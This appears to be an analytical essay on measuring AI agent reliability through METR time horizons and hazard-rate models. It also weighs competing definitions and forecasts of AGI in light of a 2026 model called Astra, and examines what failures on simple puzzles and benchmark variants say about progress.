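Most jobs involve many different steps rather than one step repeated a million times. The research organization METR tests AI agents (models that work through a task using tools) on longer, more varied work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%.

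The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for the gap. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is p^T again, with minutes of human work in place of moves. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

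The agent's success rate therefore has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Adding a disk has roughly the same effect.

The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or 0.32 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 19 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 15. Ord points out that the pattern would make sense if long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. He claimed only that the data gave no strong reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant rate, not that the rate was exactly constant.

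The formula fits the human results in METR's data badly. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, while his own rule is to square it.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but notes that averaging over people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

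Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the formula well either. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, a 50% horizon that long would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Calculated from the 27-minute horizon instead, the expected success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes would be only about 9%, so Opus 4.5 does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

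The difference is much larger at high success rates. Under Ord's formula, the model's 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes. METR fits a different curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. Extending that curve through the same two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them is a good reason not to estimate very high reliability from a 50% horizon.

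### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton and concludes that an agent's chance of failing per minute of human work falls as it gets further into a task. This would fit Opus 4.5's results.

Another explanation, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper, is that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate on each task, but a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest.

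| Task length | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 97% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 93% | 59% |
| 5 hours | 0.1% | 71% | 35% |

If the agent failed at a constant rate, its 73% success rate at 30 minutes would fall to about 4% or 5% at five hours, not 35%. Nearly all the successes at five hours come from the easier kind of task, though the averages alone would suggest that the agent became more dependable as it went on.

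Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fit can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely they are measured. Running the same task more than once can help separate the explanations. In the example, two runs of a harder 30-minute task have a 25% chance of both succeeding, the same as the chance that one run of a harder one-hour task succeeds. The two chances are also equal for the easier tasks, so they are equal on average. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the curve for two successes should therefore match the curve for one success at twice the task length. If the rate rises during a task, the matching length should be less than double, because the later minutes carry more risk.

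Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested a rising rate. Results from the later release were less clear. Three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison again showed signs of a rising rate, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

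These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate might also mean only that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. Zhao checked the proofs, but the preprint still needs independent review. Ord's revised conclusion does seem to go beyond what the success curves can establish. Better evidence would come from stopping the same task at several points and running each part repeatedly.

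### Success on every attempt

Repeated runs also measure an agent's consistency, which an average success rate leaves out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Consistency in the steps matters to an auditor who has to check what the agent did, even if the result was correct.

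A common measure of the first kind is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt, its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If it always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^5 is 80%.

In METR's data, an agent that repeats a task usually either succeeds every time or fails every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which this was true of 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that it can't do, rather than from random slips on tasks that it can.

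Random slips still matter, though. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers three possible causes of such inconsistency in agents that operate a computer: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between attempts. Voting on each step, as in the twenty-disk experiment, deals mainly with randomness. It would do little for an agent that had misunderstood its user, since every vote could repeat the same misunderstanding.

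## Has AGI arrived, or when is it expected, under each definition?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date AGI's arrival to about that time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

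Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his financial interest in the claim: Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and stands to sell the 400,000 further chips that Huang mentioned in the same post. That interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell the chips, though it doesn't make him wrong.

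Neither man offered much that anyone could test. AGI Society reviewed both claims on 10 September and found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either. The Next Web says Brockman did use one of OpenAI's definitions, "generally smarter than humans". But Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans that phrase refers to, at which tasks, and with which tools. Brockman later replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), which makes his claim hard to check against any one model's results.

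Huang had made a similar claim in March, according to Jacobs's *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (2026). Lex Fridman proposed building a $1 billion company as the test, and Huang accepted it with a caveat: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. So in March he was claiming only that an AI could create a business that was briefly worth $1 billion. His September post didn't mention the test. The analyst Gil Luria calls such a company "a hypothetical" until someone builds one, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

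### Astra's results under each definition

Astra comes closest to meeting the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, which requires a system to learn "any skill" as efficiently as people do. It nearly meets that standard in the games of ARC-AGI-3 when software preserves its reasoning between moves.

Meeting the "any skill" part of the definition would take much more. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that ARC Prize itself cautioned that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence. He confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but Information Age doesn't quote him naming one.

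Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism from independent researchers, who say Astra's records depend on heavily optimized prompts. Prompt optimization can't explain most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra also far outscored OpenAI's previous model in the foundation's standard harness.

Astra doesn't seem to have a published score on the ten abilities of a well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues list. It probably still has a serious gap in one of them, storing long-term memories. Forrester observes that what Astra learns during a game "dies with the run". If that also holds outside the games, Astra would earn few or none of the 10 points for that ability, and its total couldn't go much above 90%. Nobody can yet fill in DeepMind's profile of ten faculties for Astra, because good tests are lacking.

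OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the closest evidence for this comes from tests of computer use. On one such test, OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. These scores don't compare Astra with people who do such work for a living, so they can't show directly that it falls short. But they give little support to the claim that it already does most paid work better than people.

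The evidence from mathematics is uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, which is far beyond any well-educated adult who isn't a specialist. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a different, more capable internal model produced that proof, and that Astra only helped to formalize it (write it in a symbolic language that software can check) and verify it. A company can have one model that finds proofs and another that operates a computer without either model being able to do both.

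AGI Society also lists older proposals. It has evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot.

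| Definition of AGI | Closest evidence about Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Results on unfamiliar games | Most kinds of environment; nobody can compute the full measure |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | Skills outside closed games |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Strong results in mathematics | Scores for the ten abilities, especially long-term memory |
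| Reaches the human median in ten faculties (DeepMind) | Scattered results | Suitable tests for many of the faculties |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | 41.4% to 72.6% on three tests of computer and office work | A comparison with workers across the economy |
| Builds a $1 billion company (Fridman) | None | An example |
| Combines adaptiveness with reliable computation (Marcus) | Wrote its own programs to solve games | Success rates on long calculations over many attempts |

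Forrester says that AGI has arrived, under its own definition. Its first stage, "competent AGI", has to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. In Forrester's view, Astra easily meets the requirement to build tools, barely meets the one to teach itself, and collaborates unreliably. These judgements may well be fair, but it is odd to call a system general if it needs close supervision in a single domain, and it certainly isn't the "highly autonomous" system of OpenAI's charter. Forrester and someone who uses the charter could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

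Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

### The claim that AGI was here before Astra

Seven months before Astra's release, four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already had human-level intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for the university.

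They take general intelligence to mean breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They reach this definition by ruling out requirements that generally intelligent people don't meet. Individual people make mistakes, know little about most subjects and rarely discover anything revolutionary, so general intelligence can't require perfection, mastery of everything, or abilities beyond those of people. It can't require a working body either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking had it while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

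Chen and his colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific work, which few people achieve. They say the leading models had passed the first two tiers, and that we would not require more than that to credit a person with general intelligence.

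The first tier is weak evidence. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people. If the test measured human-level intelligence, a machine shouldn't beat real people at it so easily. The judges must have been responding to something else, such as a chatty style.

The second tier is stronger, but it relies on inferring broad ability from specific achievements, which works better for people than for machines. We expect a student who wins an olympiad medal to be able to follow a film or plan a trip, because these abilities usually go together in people. They may not in a language model, which can train on more competition problems than anyone could read in a lifetime.

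Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, make this point in their reply. Benchmarks test particular skills under controlled conditions, and developers often train models on similar questions. They cite medical studies in which models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, but gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions. A model that can answer without key information is presumably relying on something else, such as familiar patterns in exam questions, and could make serious mistakes with a real patient.

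They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs are new to them, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. In another study, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

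The news study is good evidence, but it doesn't show that one has to look inside the machine, because the models' misplaced confidence was itself behaviour that a better test would have caught. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, but Legg and Hutter's definition is entirely about behaviour. It requires success in a huge range of environments rather than on a short list of tests. The reply makes a stronger case that Chen and his colleagues sampled too little behaviour than that they were wrong to rely on behaviour at all.

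Its economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, which they consider hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, and a machine as clever as an educated adult might still be too expensive or too legally awkward to use widely. The paper also predates Astra, so its claim that models struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on human help needs rechecking.

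In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio objects to the *Nature* claim by tracing it to functionalism, roughly the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works rather than what it is made of. But one can reject functionalism and still accept that AGI has arrived, because most definitions of AGI, starting with Gubrud's in 1997, don't require a mind in this sense.

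The two sides disagree less about reliability than they seem to, because neither demands perfection. Chen and his colleagues reject perfect reliability as a commercial standard that nobody applies to individual people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want a system that keeps working when conditions change a little, which we expect of a competent adult. Neither side in this exchange requires long, exact calculation.

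### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has a more concrete test to offer. On 30 December 2024, he made a bet about AI with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' conflicts and motives.
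2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about them, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert.
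7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can verify.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides the outcome. The judges may count a task if a system could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

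Marcus doesn't think Astra is close. His first reaction, quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that no AI to date had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. After Huang's post, Business Today reported that he put the number at one or two. Task 4 seems a natural candidate because of ARC-AGI-3, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to task 10, but the bet's test is much stricter and requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

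The bet's scoring supports Forrester's charge that Marcus has moved the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". Judging by the order of the list, the last group is tasks 7 to 10. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six points and need at least two more from the last group to pass. Even if one of those was turning proofs into symbols, the other would have to be a Pulitzer-calibre pair of books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, so hardly anyone who has ever lived would pass.

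Under the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet, success on eight tasks is "strong evidence" of generality, but the terms don't rule out AGI in a system that succeeds on fewer, so failing would establish very little. The tasks come from two earlier lists by Marcus, one about AGI and one about matching leading humans, so the bet was never presented as a description of an ordinary adult. Business Today nevertheless calls it a definition, and Roytburg writes that Marcus and Brundage drew it up to make the well-educated-adult standard tangible. But the bet came before Hendrycks and colleagues published that standard, and very few well-educated adults could do one of its tasks, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

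Several of the tasks require reliability: no invented legal cases, no bugs in 10,000 lines of code, no failures in 20 proofs. The last two also require exact symbolic work. But the terms don't bar the system from using other software, so a model could run its code and correct the errors before handing it over. None of the ten tasks requires a long calculation without tools, unlike the Tower of Hanoi tests in which models had none.

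In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast came more than a year and a half before Astra, so it is only of historical interest.

### What forecasters are waiting for

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do four things:

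- Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition.
- Score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

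The harder question, by Anthony (2020), drops the word "weakly". According to the mirrored version of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

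Forecasts on both questions have moved a good deal. The median for general AI was June 2033 in October 2025. For weakly general AI, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028 in June 2026. Later readings differ. One from late July gives 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, while another list of the site's questions, which is hard to date exactly, gives 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. Because these medians can shift by a year or two within months, they shouldn't carry much weight on their own.

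Both Metaculus questions also depend on a public announcement. Live Science reports that OpenAI has abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If companies keep their strongest models private, a system could meet the criteria some time before Metaculus counts it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

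AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. For a similar question about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't formed a settled view of either question. The survey is nearly three years old and predates reasoning models.

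| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Does it require reliable computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | 2027 or 2028 | No, beyond school mathematics |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests | 2030 or 2032 | Only for short programs, at 90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | In effect, yes |
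| AI Impacts, every task | Machines outdo workers at every task | 2047 | In effect, yes |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Machines outdo workers in every occupation | 2116 | In effect, yes |

No forecast in the table separately requires exact computation. But payroll clerks and engineers use computers, so a machine that has to outdo them must calculate about as reliably as they do with software. It could presumably use software too, since "unaided" in the AI Impacts question means without human help. These definitions therefore require the system as a whole to compute reliably, but leave open whether the neural network does any of the computing.

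The more demanding definitions in the table have later dates, but different people made these forecasts at different times. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2050 could come from who answered rather than what they were asked.

Financial markets are another source of forecasts. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to AGI because they also reflect competition, risk and interest rates. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that real rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, so they should be near 10% if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes only part of that to AI companies' spending. He also cites a study that found long-term government bond yields fell by an average of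 more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases.

This is decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon, though they can be wrong. It is much weaker evidence about AGI defined by mental abilities, because a machine could match an educated adult and add far less than 10% to growth.

### How much later does a stricter success rate arrive?

People who agree on how fast AI is improving can still give different dates for AGI if they require different levels of reliability, such as success half the time or almost every time. We can roughly calculate the gap between those dates using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate.

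Suppose that all of an agent's horizons double every four months, close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate in May 2026. Then the delay before a stricter horizon catches up is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / stricter horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach a given task length about 14 months after the 50% horizon did. If models first had an even chance of completing month-long tasks in January 2028, they would reach 80% on tasks of that length around March 2029.

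For higher success rates, the answer depends on how the chance of failure changes with task length. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. The table compares that assumption with the kind of curve METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.5's two measured horizons.

| Required success rate | Delay with a constant failure rate | Delay with a METR-style curve |
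|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 2 years | 3 years 9 months |
| 99.9% | 3 years 2 months | 5 years 8 months |

In the example, 99% success on month-long tasks would come in early 2030 or late 2031, depending on the curve. A success rate of 99.9% would come in 2031 at the earliest.

Only the 14-month delay is based on measured horizons, and those come from a single model. The delays at 99% and above are extrapolated. All of them also depend on the gap between horizons staying the same as models improve. Developers might narrow the gap by adding checks, much as Meyerson and colleagues used voting to remove errors from Tower of Hanoi solutions, or it might widen if training mainly helps with tasks that models already complete half the time. A slower trend would lengthen every delay proportionally, so with a doubling time of seven months, the 14 months would become 24.

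METR's tasks cover only a few technical fields, so a 99% success rate on them wouldn't establish AGI under any of the definitions above. The agents also use tools, and many of their failures have nothing to do with arithmetic. A calculator can already make a system's sums exact, but it doesn't prevent an agent from misreading its instructions or stopping halfway through a task. The delay therefore applies to dependable work as a whole.

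## Are failures on simple puzzles evidence against AGI soon?

In his June 2025 essay, Marcus points out that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, and that students in their first AI course still do so routinely. If a billion-dollar system can't, he says, the chances that "models like Claude or o3" will reach AGI "seem truly remote".

This is a claim about one kind of model, so it doesn't rule out AGI arriving soon by another route. Marcus himself says that other forms of deep learning may eventually thrive, especially ones that work better with symbols. But most people who expect AGI soon expect it to come from language models, and against them the argument needs four premises:

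- The failure reflects a general weakness, not a quirk of the puzzle or the prompt.
- Later models will have the same weakness.
- Tools won't remove it.
- A system with the weakness can't be an AGI.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were true.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the premise about a general weakness is true in a narrow form. Models from 2025 made mistakes in long chains of exact steps on several tasks, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed at chains of 127 steps without tools. The premise about tools is false for this puzzle, since even models that failed at nine disks solved thirteen with Python. Whether an AGI could have the weakness depends on the definition, but the definitions based on paid work let the system use a computer.

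Marcus could repair the argument by treating the puzzle as evidence of a broader weakness, such as an inability to reason reliably about anything unfamiliar. A calculator wouldn't fix that, and no AGI could have it. But one puzzle can't establish a weakness that broad. We would need to know how models do on many other simple tests, and whether their failures persist.

### How far a failure should move a forecast

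Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI is far off and a 40% chance that it is near, so the odds of "far" are 60 to 40, or 1.5. After a model fails a test:

new odds of "far" = old odds × (chance of failure if AGI is far / chance of failure if AGI is near)

If today's models would be equally likely to fail in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the forecast stays the same. The table shows three possibilities, with made-up numbers.

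| Chance of failure if AGI is far | Chance of failure if AGI is near | "Far" after a failure | "Far" after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| 95% | 30% | 83% | 10% |

Marcus's conclusion requires something like the bottom row, in which models on the way to AGI would usually pass. For the Tower of Hanoi without tools, the middle row seems more realistic. Even if AGI were near, developers would have little reason to teach a model to write out 255 moves when it can write a short program to generate them.

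The last column matters because a forecaster can't count only the failures. The forecast before the test must equal the average of the two possible forecasts after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the middle row, the forecast is 61 after a failure, which has a 93% chance, and 43 after a success, which has a 7% chance, so the weighted average is about 60. In his follow-up essay, Marcus says that when a bigger model solves a puzzle, outsiders can't tell whether the model has really improved or its developers trained it on that problem. His point is reasonable, but if he gives successes little weight, he can give failures much weight only if they were surprising.

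The failures didn't surprise him. He says he has been telling people for almost thirty years that these systems generalize poorly. If a forecaster was 93% sure that the models would fail, seeing them fail can't raise the forecaster's confidence in a conclusion from 60% to more than 65%, whatever the forecaster's other estimates are. The Apple results should have had more effect on people who expected the models to succeed.

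How a tester found the failure also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, argues that failing a particular test doesn't show that a model can't do the task, and that a failure is weaker evidence the more adversarial the example. Suppose a critic tries 200 simple questions and publishes one that the model gets wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 98% of such searches, and a model that is right 90% of the time will practically always make one. The published mistake is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two models made it.

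Marcus replies that the results on Apple's four puzzles match those of dozens of earlier papers. Many weak pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent failures, each with the odds in the middle row, would raise the forecast from 60% to 72%. But if all ten had the same cause, such as mistakes in long written calculations, they would raise it little more than a single failure would.

### Marcus's questions from 2020

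In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, when asked to continue a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. He called these failures a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" when continuing one of their stories, in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

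The blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the questions on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). He described a cycle in which Gary Marcus shows that a model fails at trivial tasks, a bigger model of the same kind succeeds at them, and the critics then find slightly harder ones. In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), another blogger put the same 15 questions to GPT-4.

| Questions | First result | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
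|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from January 2020 | GPT-2: none right | 5 to 7 right | 9 right |
| 6 from August 2020 | GPT-3: none right | 4.5 right | 6 right |
| Full August 2020 set | GPT-3: 45% right | 50% right | No result |

The last row comes from *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), for which Davis and Marcus reran all their examples from August 2020 to check Alexander's claim. The new answers were less bizarre but only slightly better under strict marking. They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new version did worse on. For example, GPT-3 got a sum about frogs on a log (six, minus two, plus three) right in 2020 and wrong in 2022.

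This is a good objection. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on both runs would get about three right, on average, if retested on six it had failed. It would get four or more right about a third of the time without having improved at all. But the full rerun isn't strong evidence of stagnation either, because with only 80 examples, the true change could have been anything from a decline of several points to a rise of more than 15.

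GPT-4's perfect score is harder to explain by chance. One reader objected that Marcus's questions were famous by then and had probably got into the training data. Another tried a couple of reworded versions and found that they worked just as well, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists later tests of mathematics, poetic metre and images, but nobody seems to have rerun the full commonsense set. In one of the later tests, OpenAI's o1-preview was "very much stronger" on his mathematics and science problems than GPT-4 had been in August 2023, according to a passage quoted by a reader of Marcus's newsletter. That result is stronger evidence than most, because Davis is one of the critics.

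Some of the failures Marcus has published were out of date when they appeared. For example, he listed mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, including a table of US states that left several out. A critic gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model then available for $20 a month, and it listed all 50.

Replying to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepts that newer models are more likely to get any given example right. But he says the general problem is that they still lack a model of how the world works, so new failures in physical, social and practical reasoning are still easy to find. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of them within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4.

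Alexander turned down the bet because people on both sides expected Marcus to win it, so it wouldn't have settled much. Someone who thinks that models improve steadily would also have expected many failures in GPT-4, though fewer than in earlier models. To distinguish the two views, Marcus would have had to predict how many questions GPT-4 would get wrong in a new set, chosen without testing them on the model first.

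Alexander concedes that someone could fix a particular flaw in ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, without making it intelligent. Marcus could therefore still be right about a missing ability despite the later successes. But those successes show that the questions he published were a poor way to detect it, and that forecasters who expected the failures to last would have been wrong within about three years.

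### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier study from Apple, used a more systematic method than a list of odd questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. Someone who understands a problem should do about equally well on its variants. The 25 models tested did worse on them, which the researchers took as a sign of limited logical reasoning. Marcus quotes one of the researchers as saying that changing names could alter results by about 10%.

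Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The 5,000 variants come from just 100 problems, and a model that gets one version of a problem wrong is likely to get others wrong too. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The researchers therefore gave each problem its own difficulty level in their analysis.

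They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems. After they accounted for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. When they reworded the prompt or asked for Python code, five of the eight affected models no longer showed a significant change under any of the new prompts.

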